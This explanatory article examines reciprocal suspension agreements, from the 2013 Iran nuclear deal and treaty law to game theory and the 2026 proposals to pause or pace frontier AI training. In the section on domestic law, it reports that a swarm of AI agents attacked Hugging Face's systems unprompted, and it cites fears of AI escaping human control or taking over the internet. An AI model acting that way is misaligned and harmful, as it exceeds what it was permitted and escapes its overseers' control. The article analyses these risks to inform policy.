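# Reciprocal suspension agreements and disputes over whether they were kept

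## What a reciprocal suspension is

A reciprocal suspension is an arrangement in which one party temporarily stops an activity in exchange for another party's promise to stop too or take some other step. Governments use them in disputes over weapons, sanctions and trade, and some people worried about artificial intelligence (AI) now want one for the training of the most capable models.

A short, well-known example is the nuclear deal that Iran made in Geneva in November 2013 with the E3/EU+3, a group of six governments (Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Russia and China) working with the European Union. Under E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran would for six months enrich no uranium above 5%, open no new enrichment sites and make no further advances at three named facilities. "In return", the other side would suspend sanctions on Iranian petrochemicals, gold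 and the car industry, and pause its efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would check the nuclear measures. The deal could be renewed after six months if both sides agreed.

The return step is what the other side promised Iran. Performance means doing what one promised, to the extent and by the date promised. Most of the trouble with these deals is over performance.

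### What a pause in AI training would stop

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model is built. Staff first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its weights). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then build the model into a product, release it and keep updating it. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds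 of millions of dollars.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, and developers measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A pause on "large training runs" is in effect a cap on compute per run, so it affects pre-training most. A developer could keep to such a cap and still release better models. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more compute at the time of use. They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one; one such job reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting pre-training.

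### The five parts

Suppose two frontier developers, Alder and Birch (both invented), agree that each will stop training runs above a stated size for six months and that each will admit an inspector. To work, their agreement must specify five things: the activity suspended, the step taken in return, the order and dates of these steps, who judges whether each side has done its part, and how the suspension ends or resumes. If any of these is missing, the companies can end up in a dispute even if neither has lied.

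Alder and Birch might define the suspended activity as any training run above 10^26 operations, counting pre-training and all later training of the same model together. If they promised only to "pause large training", Alder might let a run that began in December finish, while Birch moved its chips to reinforcement learning on a model it already had. Each would think it had paused and the other had cheated. The diplomats of 2013 anticipated this kind of problem and attached a footnote to Iran's promise of no "further advances" at the Natanz enrichment plant. Under the footnote, Iran would not feed uranium gas into centrifuges that were installed but idle and would not install additional ones, though it could replace existing machines with others of the same type.

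The return step is simple here because both sides promise the same thing. In return for stopping, Alder gets Birch's stop and access for an inspector, and Birch gets the same from Alder. If Birch had promised only "corresponding restraint", it could have postponed a product launch and claimed to have kept its promise, while Alder left its chips idle and waited for Birch to halt training. Return steps of a different kind need even more care, including about who is making the promise. In the 2013 deal, the US Administration undertook to refrain from new nuclear-related sanctions "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", which left room for argument over whether a sanctions law passed by Congress would count as a breach.

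Then the calendar. Both companies stop on 1 January, both admit inspectors by 15 January, and the pause runs to 30 June. Without those dates Alder can decline to idle its chips until its inspector is inside Birch's data centre, and Birch can refuse entry until Alder's chips are idle. By March each can truthfully complain that the other has not begun. (Exchange in instalments is one way out.)

Somebody also has to rule on what the inspectors find. Suppose the power draw at Alder's largest site jumps in April, and Birch's inspector suspects a forbidden run while Alder attributes the jump to customer demand. The dispute stays unresolved unless the companies have named a panel to decide it, with one member each and a third whom both accept. In the Iran agreement, the IAEA was responsible for verifying the nuclear measures, while a Joint Commission of the parties themselves was to monitor implementation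 and deal with disputes. No outside body was responsible for judging whether the sanctions relief had arrived.

The last part is the rule for ending the pause or resuming runs. Alder and Birch could agree that the pause lapses on 30 June unless both renew it, and that if the panel finds a breach, the injured company may resume after fourteen days. Without the first clause, Alder might start a run on 1 July and Birch might accuse it of a breach, having thought the pause would last until talks on a longer deal had finished. Without the second, it would be unclear whether one oversized run by Birch in March frees Alder to restart everything or only to match that run. A snapback, a rule that restores a suspended measure without a new agreement, settles such questions in advance.

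States that write no such rule fall back on general treaty law, which is slow. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) entitles one party to a bilateral treaty to suspend or terminate it after a material breach by the other. But under Article 65, the injured state must first give notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If the other state objects, the two must seek a settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either may ask for a conciliation commission, whose report does not bind them. A six-month suspension would have ended long before then. Article 60 does not override the parties' own provisions on breach, so states drafting a short suspension have good reason to include some.

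### Terms that are easy to confuse

Under Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention*, terminating a treaty releases states from any further performance. Under Article 72, suspending one releases them only for the period of the suspension, leaves their legal relations otherwise intact and bars them from acts that tend to obstruct resumption. The same distinction applies to Alder and Birch, although they are companies suspending an activity rather than states suspending a treaty. A developer that ended its programme of large runs would sell the chips and disband the team, whereas one that suspended it would keep both.

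A moratorium is a declared stop to an activity, often without a treaty and open to withdrawal at will. If Alder alone announces that it will do no large runs until the summer, it may hope that Birch will follow, but Birch can carry on and Alder can change its mind in March without either committing a breach. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were one-sided in this way. In a mutual pledge, each party stops in exchange for the other stopping, so a lapse by one gives the other a grievance and usually a claim to be released from its own pledge.

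Reciprocity can arise without a pledge. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod gives the example of the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could retaliate by shelling theirs. They did this against the orders of their own high commands, and the restraint lasted because the same small units faced each other for long periods.

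People most often confuse monitoring with verification. Monitoring is collecting information on what a party does, and verification is judging from that information whether the party has kept its promise. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Satellites and on-site inspectors supply the data, and analysts sort it and compare sources. Evaluation, the step at which a government decides whether the other side has complied, is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because some ambiguity nearly always remains in the data or in the treaty's wording. This is true even when there is a lot of data. In the first eleven months of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, the two governments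 exchanged over 1,700 notifications and carried out 33 inspections, and each still had to judge for itself whether the other had complied. In the invented case, the reading on Alder's power meter is monitoring, and the panel's finding that a forbidden run caused it is verification.

### Why a temporary stop is easier to agree, and easier to lose

A party that suspends something for six months risks less by misjudging the future than a party that signs a permanent limit. Governments seem to act accordingly. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos found that most of a random sample of 234 international agreements had a finite term. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested a formal model on a random sample and found that states use finite terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk.

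Koremenos's best example is coffee. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that would lock in their dominance, while African producers with fast-growing output wanted room to expand. She argues that a permanent division would have been impossible to negotiate. Everyone signed because the agreement had a limited term and would be renegotiated at the end. Between the agreements of 1962 and 1983, Brazil's share of the quota fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The leader and the follower in an AI race are in much the same position. A permanent freeze would lock in the leader's advantage, or lose it if the follower cheated, and neither can be sure which would happen.

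Bargaining is another reason to keep the term short. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) models agreement in two phases, in which states first haggle over the terms and then live under them. A deal they expect to last is easier to enforce, but it can take longer to reach because each state gains more by holding out for better terms. States have less to gain by holding out over a six-month deal.

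Temporary steps also help governments save face. The Geneva text lists both sides' obligations as "voluntary measures", and several of Iran's begin "Iran announces that". Each government could tell its public that it had chosen to take these steps for a limited time and had not conceded any principle.

Being easy to undo is also the arrangement's weakness, because everything needed to undo it stays in place. Iran's idle centrifuges stayed installed, and the sanctions laws were not repealed. Alder's engineers can spend the pause preparing data and planning the next run so that it starts on the first permitted day, and Birch, knowing this, will do the same. The penalty for cheating is also small. A company that breaks a six-month pause in month five risks losing only one month of the other's restraint, unless it expects the pause to be renewed.

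### The incentive to cheat

Game theorists model the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the Rand Corporation around 1950. With the payoffs that Axelrod uses, the game looks like this for Alder and Birch. Alder's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Birch pauses | Birch trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
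| **Alder trains in secret** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 3 by pausing and 5 by training. If Birch trains, Alder gets 0 by pausing and 1 by training. Alder does better by training either way, and so does Birch, so both train and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paused. Neither has to dislike or misjudge the other for this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

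The problem can remain even when one side is sincere. Suppose Birch would rather share a pause than exploit one, so that its payoff for training while Alder pauses drops from 5 to 2. If Alder trains, Birch still prefers training, with a payoff of 1, to pausing, with a payoff of 0. So if Birch knows that Alder's payoffs are as in the table, it will expect Alder to train and will train too. This problem is a large part of the case for inspectors.

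Repetition changes the calculation because a company that cheats now can lose the benefits of cooperation later. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Pausing for good is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating once, and facing a rival that trains from then on, is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Pausing is at least as good when *w* is one half or more. Axelrod calls this effect of later rounds on the present choice the shadow of the future. In his computer tournaments the winning strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

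Slow detection makes cooperation much harder to sustain. If a breach goes unnoticed for *k* rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each, and the condition becomes *w*^*k* ≥ ½. With monthly rounds, *w* must be at least 0.5 if a breach comes to light within a month, and at least about 0.89 if it stays hidden for six months. Axelrod concludes that arms control agreements can be stable only if violations come to light soon enough.

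A known end date weakens a pause in a different way. Nobody can punish cheating in the final month, so both companies expect it then. That removes the reason to comply in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Taken strictly, this means no pause with a fixed end can hold. Koremenos concludes nearly the opposite, that a finite term can make a promise credible because each party can see that keeping it for that long is in its interest. The two conclusions are more compatible than they seem, because the coffee agreements she studied came in a series and no exporter could be sure which would be the last. For an AI pause, a believable prospect of renewal probably matters more than whether the first term is six months or twelve.

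The table also assumes that the payoffs stay the same from round to round, and in AI they may not. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following country that can enter a pause voluntarily, pay to monitor each other and advance in secret. As compute grows during the pause, a secret effort needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. That shortens the response window, which is the time left to counter a breach once it is detected. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation holds through month 18.9. Under that example's assumptions, a six-month pause could survive two renewals of the same length but would fail during the third.

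## Four views on pausing AI in exchange for a pause by others

No two frontier developers have signed an agreement like the one between Alder and Birch, and developers, officials and critics still disagree about whether any should. Some would pause only if their rivals verifiably paused too, while others would pause first and negotiate afterwards. Many who want a slower pace would have governments slow their own companies by law, without an exchange. Others think nobody should pause. Individuals don't always keep to one position. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, wants a slowdown by law and rejects a general pause, yet his company has said it would expect to join a mutual one.

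Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, made the question urgent in 2026. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they thought this overstated the gain in productivity. Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. If that gap closes, a model could design its own successor without human help, and the pace of development would depend on the supply of compute rather than on people.

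### Pause only if rivals verifiably pause too

Favaro and Clark think it would probably be good to slow AI down if anyone could do so effectively. They fear a slowdown that only careful developers observe, because the least cautious would use it to catch up and everyone could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore made its support conditional, writing that it would expect to slow its own work, or stop for a time, if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

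The payoff table for Alder and Birch shows why a company might insist that its rivals pause too. A developer that pauses while its rival trains gets the worst payoff, and the public gains little because the rival still builds its model. Favaro and Clark make a similar point about a pause by a single laboratory. It could start at once, but it would mainly change which company was ahead.

The heads of two leading laboratories had discussed the stakes that January, in a Davos session on what follows artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is smarter than humans at just about everything. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei speaks of "immense and grave risks" and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, of "uncharted territory". Anthropic's condition suits an executive who believes all of this but still refuses to stop alone.

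Under Favaro and Clark's condition for a pause, several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, must stop on the same terms, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. The terms must also specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They concede that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that governments can verify limits on a complex technology. But such verification regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think AI developers have that long.

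The obvious complaint is that Anthropic may never have to keep this promise. It wrote that it "expects" to pause, gave no date, and made the pledge depend on a verification system that does not exist. It also did not say who would decide whether its rivals had met the condition. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the word "China" never appears in the company's analysis, although a global pause would require Beijing's cooperation.

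Anthropic's own record adds to the suspicion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safeguards, used to commit the company to halt development if safety lagged behind capability, regardless of what others did. Anthropic deleted that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own* draws the contrast in its title. Fortune (2026) noted that the June report came a week after the company filed confidential papers for a share listing.

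The change matters most for what would count as a breach. Under the old policy, compliance depended on how capable Anthropic's models were and how good its safeguards were. An outsider with access could compare the two and accuse the company of breaking its word. Compliance with the June pledge depends on what other companies do, so Anthropic can train at full speed for years without a breach as long as one serious rival keeps going.

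Anthropic's pledge resembles tit for tat without the cooperative first move, which becomes a problem if every developer adopts the same policy. Two companies that each wait for the other's verified stop will both keep training, even if both would prefer a shared pause. They could avoid this by setting a date for everyone to stop together, but someone would have to propose it and the inspectors would have to be ready.

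Supporters of the conditional pledge reasonably reply that the old promise was unlikely to last because it would have penalised the company that kept it and left its competitors free. The new pledge came with an undertaking to help build the missing verification, and outsiders can judge Anthropic by whether it does. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, and called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. The evaluators had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). However, they can show rivals only what Anthropic is doing, and the company's condition also requires evidence from those rivals, including laboratories in China.

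### Pause first, then negotiate

Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop and proposes policies for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on 1 December, Lifland (2026) says he doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Even allowing for help from AI, he expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably can't reach safety by slowing down on its own, and it needs a deal.

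To get one, he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown, perhaps modelled on his group's *AI 2040: Plan A* or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

A Chinese official who hears an American company offer to stop if China stops cannot easily tell whether the offer is sincere or a tactic, since the company can make it without giving anything up. Halting research across the American industry would be a more credible signal, because it would require a large sacrifice that a bluffing government would be unlikely to make. The pause would also remove one of China's reasons to hurry, which is the fear that the Americans are about to get too far ahead to catch.

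Lifland thinks the United States should resume development after the initial suspension if, and only if, the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless. The United States should then go as slowly as it can without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China as well.

Critics of pausing worry first about what happens while others keep building. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if only American companies stopped, the danger of an AI system escaping human control might not shrink at all, because Chinese companies already build models near the frontier. The danger would come from Chinese models instead, which would catch up with the American ones and eventually pass them.

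ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the best available estimates of how soon Chinese laboratories would catch up. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because American companies tend to hold their best models back for longer before release. If Chinese laboratories kept up their present pace while American ones made no progress, they would catch up in seven to nine months.

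Chinese laboratories might not keep up that pace, because some of it comes from following American ones. The author compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven, and buy specialised datasets months later at a fraction of the original price. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. That alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes roughly half of it. If the American laboratories stopped, the Chinese ones would have nothing new to copy, and their last few months of catching up should be the slowest.

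This reply helps Lifland, but less than it first seems to. ChinaTalk's estimates concern milder measures, such as limits on compute or longer delays before release, and the author expects limits on inputs to take away a sizeable part of the United States' lead. A complete halt would reduce the lead further. The benefit Chinese laboratories get from following American ones may also be shrinking already. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest from it by 90–99%. If that holds, an American halt would take away less of what Chinese laboratories now rely on. ChinaTalk doubts that it will hold, because resellers offer access through overseas proxies and a coding model's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

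The fallback also has a weakness. Lifland would resume if Beijing "seems determined" to race, but he doesn't set a deadline or say who would decide. A Chinese government that wanted to gain ground could keep talking and appear undecided while the American lead shrank. A fixed deadline would limit the loss, but Beijing would then know exactly how long it needed to stall. Much therefore depends on whether a pause makes the other side more willing to deal, since that is what Washington would be giving up lead time to gain.

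### Slow down at home by law

Domestic law is an option for those who would rather not depend on a foreign government's response. The idea grew out of a wider call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down, which is a more modest request than a pause.

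Amodei took up the phrase in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China.

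In November he turned to legislation. Voluntary action by individual companies would not be enough, he argued, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports, and he promised to make such a law a priority. Anthropic had by then put off the start of its next model's pre-training and begun a 14-day version of one of the rules he wanted. The law itself would apply to companies developing AI at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

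1. Companies assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before they release it. They disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that the government approves, test and audit the models. Through a defined procedure, the authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
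3. Companies give independent evaluators access close to an employee's, so that they can check how the safeguards work in practice.
4. When a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company waits some 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. If a model reaches a given level of capability without safety and security to match, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

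The waiting period is the most novel of these. A ban on all AI assistance would be impractical, because companies have long used AI for routine parts of the work, such as filtering data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds another, with no human understanding any of them. Amodei wants a line somewhere between these extremes. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped shape the next one.

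A law of this kind changes the incentives that make mutual pledges fragile. If secret training carries an expected penalty of *p*, the payoff table changes so that Alder gets 5 − *p* by training while Birch pauses and 1 − *p* if both train, compared with 3 and 0 for pausing. Once *p* is above 2, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other or wait for a return step. The expected penalty depends on detection. If inspectors catch only half of all secret runs, the fine must be worth more than 4.

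The AI Futures Project had offered more mechanical rules a week after the employees' letter. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives four options and claims that the US government could begin with almost no preparation. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The group regards this as a stopgap because companies could still stockpile data for later training and make existing models cheaper to run.

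Its next proposal would allow some development. A company might have to devote 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, so auditors would mostly check that the company published the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. A customer could still generate training data and sell it back to the company, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

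Alternatively, a company could automate its research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The most ambitious option is to cap risk itself, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. AI Futures Project thought this would be ideal if done well but hard to do competently. It admitted that 1% is enormous compared with the limit American regulators set for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour. By December, Lifland was arguing that safety assessments should not set companies' pace for now, and that capping the compute they spend on research would work better.

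He also used his group's model to estimate the effect of Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, the estimated delay would be about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. These are medians from wide distributions, but both delays are far shorter than the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

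Others on that side are blunter. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of Amodei's programme, but his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) calls the safety standard Anthropic aspires to "woefully inadequate".

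A more basic problem with domestic law is that it cannot make a Chinese laboratory wait 90 days, and a long enough American slowdown would eventually give China the lead. Supporters reply that if American companies slowed down, their Chinese followers would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. Amodei would also keep tight controls on chip exports. These arguments are more convincing for pacing than for a halt, because a company that loses a few months of a seven-month lead is still ahead. The United States could therefore take modest precautions alone, but domestic law would not provide the many years Lifland wants.

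### Do not pause

The first argument against pausing is that every month of delay also harms people, though nobody can identify them in advance. Amodei makes part of this argument himself, even though he wants to slow down. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later.

Part of the argument is geopolitical. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. The company expected AI to become powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and thought there was limited time to settle who would lead. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build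 the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks it can be built safely. He added that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

President Trump goes further and also rejects slowing down. In late September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. His adviser David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda", according to Fortune. Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

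Opponents of a pause also expect China to refuse one. Goldstein thinks China is determined to erase the American advantage in compute, and that its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce that advantage. If he is right, China would either refuse an offer to suspend or accept it in bad faith. However, his argument rests on China's interests, and he cites no occasion when China turned down a specific exchange. Since he wrote, the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which falls well short of a pause but shows some willingness to talk.

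Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, distrusts the people who would run a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on a partisan site hostile to Amodei's plan, summarises his complaint that Amodei writes at length about making AI systems safe but proposes nothing to ensure the honesty of the officials who could shut them down. Le Pogam also argues that companies that can afford large legal teams would help write the rules and then keep new competitors out.

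There is evidence both for and against the charge of self-interest. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and investors might well value a law that made life harder for newcomers. The proposed rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups could ignore them, but a start-up hoping to reach the frontier could not. But Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to regulate more strictly than Congress in most areas, and that compliance with an AI law should not shield a company from liability for harm. An incumbent seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. Sacks and Le Pogam give reasons to watch who drafts the law, but those reasons have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

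The harder problem for this view is that the US government already restrains AI companies. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Goldstein reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. An official could answer that holding back a release does not slow research, and that the government needs freedom to act case by case. That distinction is fair, but American companies can already have their products blocked under undisclosed rules, with no matching step from China.

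### What would settle the argument

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a delayed cure against a small chance of catastrophe. But much of it depends on factual claims that have little to do with AI in particular and that governments have tested before in other fields.

One question is whether others tend to match restraint. Lifland's plan depends on this happening often enough to justify giving up part of the American lead. If suspending first usually brings no matching pause, his plan soon reverts to its fallback, and opponents of pausing gain their best argument. Advocates of domestic pacing can accept either answer for a few months, but the longer the slowdown they want, the more difficulty they face.

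The safe order of steps depends partly on how often rivals respond to a unilateral stop. If they rarely do, Anthropic is right to wait for a simultaneous stop. But waiting is only safe if somebody eventually organises one, and the danger may grow in the meantime. Going first is safer when the stop is easy to reverse and the developer's lead will outlast the negotiation. Exchanging pauses in small steps might make it safer still, since each side would risk less at a time.

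Judging whether a pause has been kept matters to everyone except those who want no limits. Anthropic would not pause without proof that its rivals had. A domestic regulator would face a similar problem inside each company, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project proposes checking whether the work has been published, which an auditor can determine, rather than what it was for. Two rival governments would find this proposal harder to accept, because publication would give each the other's research.

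Even a good inspector may discover a breach too late. Suppose the honest side leads by seven months when both stop, and the other side secretly keeps training at its old pace. The lead will be gone after seven months. The honest side would have about five months to respond if the breach were discovered at the end of the second month, but only about one if it were discovered at the end of the sixth.

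## Whether suspending first brings a matching step

Lifland's plan to pause AI first and negotiate afterwards depends on an idea that a few American academics developed during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other too much to sign most of the arms agreements on offer, so these academics suggested that one country start alone, with a step the other could easily follow. Both governments, and later Russia's, tried versions of this with nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

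### Osgood's small steps and Schelling's clear lines

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction) in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of his rules. A government should announce a conciliatory step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and include "an explicit invitation to reciprocation in some form". It must be sincere, because Osgood expected both allies and enemies to see through a pretence. It should then take more steps in different fields and places, and the opponent should not be able to predict them.

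The other two rules seem to conflict. The government should take greater risks only to the extent that the other side has reciprocated, yet it should keep making moves for a considerable time even without a response. Presumably its moves stay small until the other side responds.

Osgood did not want anyone to disarm on trust. Wagner (1991) summarises a later version of his strategy in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*. A government takes steps too small for the other side to exploit and keeps strong armed forces throughout. It rewards a matching step with another of its own, and firmly resists any attempt to change the status quo by force. Sarah Bidgood, an arms control specialist who thinks GRIT could help the United States and Russia today, notes that Osgood's 1980 criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover.

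Under these rules, Alder might first publish the size of its largest training run, or postpone one run for a month, and ask Birch for something comparable. It would not idle all its chips. Halting AI research across the United States would be a very large first step by Osgood's standards, and would leave the country little more to offer if China responded well.

In the 1960s, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz doubted in *Unilateral Initiatives* that the other side would respond as Osgood hoped. He thought supporters of such initiatives wrongly assumed that American and Soviet society were becoming more alike. He also thought they treated the Cold War as a product of fear, when much of it came from conflicting national interests that a friendly gesture could not remove. He expected resistance at home from workers whose jobs depended on making weapons.

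Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a party which has matched several small steps may still cheat when the stakes are higher. The temptation to cheat grows with each round, and GRIT has no mechanism to deal with it. A first step could also make a deal less likely. Wagner compares GRIT with William Zartman's theory that enemies negotiate when a deadlock is hurting them both. If Zartman is right, easing the deadlock can make a settlement less urgent.

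In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005, the economist Thomas Schelling thought arms control might often consist of restraint that one side begins alone and continues only as long as the other matches it. The penalty for cheating is that the other side stops holding back too. This requires a shared interest but no trust, and Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other could make the shared interest harder to see.

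Without a signed agreement, the opponent has to work out from the first mover's behaviour what the first mover has stopped and what would count as a matching step. Schelling therefore thought that informal limits had to be simple and obvious. A halt to all nuclear tests would last better than one with exceptions that each side chose for itself, based on the size, altitude and place of the explosion. The two governments would be unlikely to choose the same exceptions, or to agree that different ones were equivalent. A total halt might favour one side, but Schelling saw some appeal in its arbitrariness, because neither government would have dictated who gained.

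The first step can be both small, as Osgood wanted, and clear, as Schelling wanted. If Alder stopped every run above 10^26 operations for one month, Birch would know exactly what to match and Alder would not lose much if Birch did nothing.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

A moratorium of this kind was already in force when Schelling wrote his essay, but it had started badly. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just completed a large series of tests, while the Americans were about to start one in the Pacific. The Americans went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

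By then the United States had made a better offer. Over the summer, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists had met in Geneva and agreed that a workable system for detecting tests was technically possible. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October, when talks about a permanent ban were due to open, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. He would renew the suspension year by year if the talks made progress and inspection was put in place. Britain made a similar offer. The Americans and the Soviets both tested heavily in October to finish before the 31st.

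The Soviet Union then tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower declared that the tests released the United States from its promise, but he continued the suspension for the time being, and the Soviet Union stopped testing. Strict tit for tat would have ended the moratorium in its first week. Wagner notes that a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two uncooperative moves in a row, would have done better than tit for tat in Axelrod's computer tournament if anyone had submitted it.

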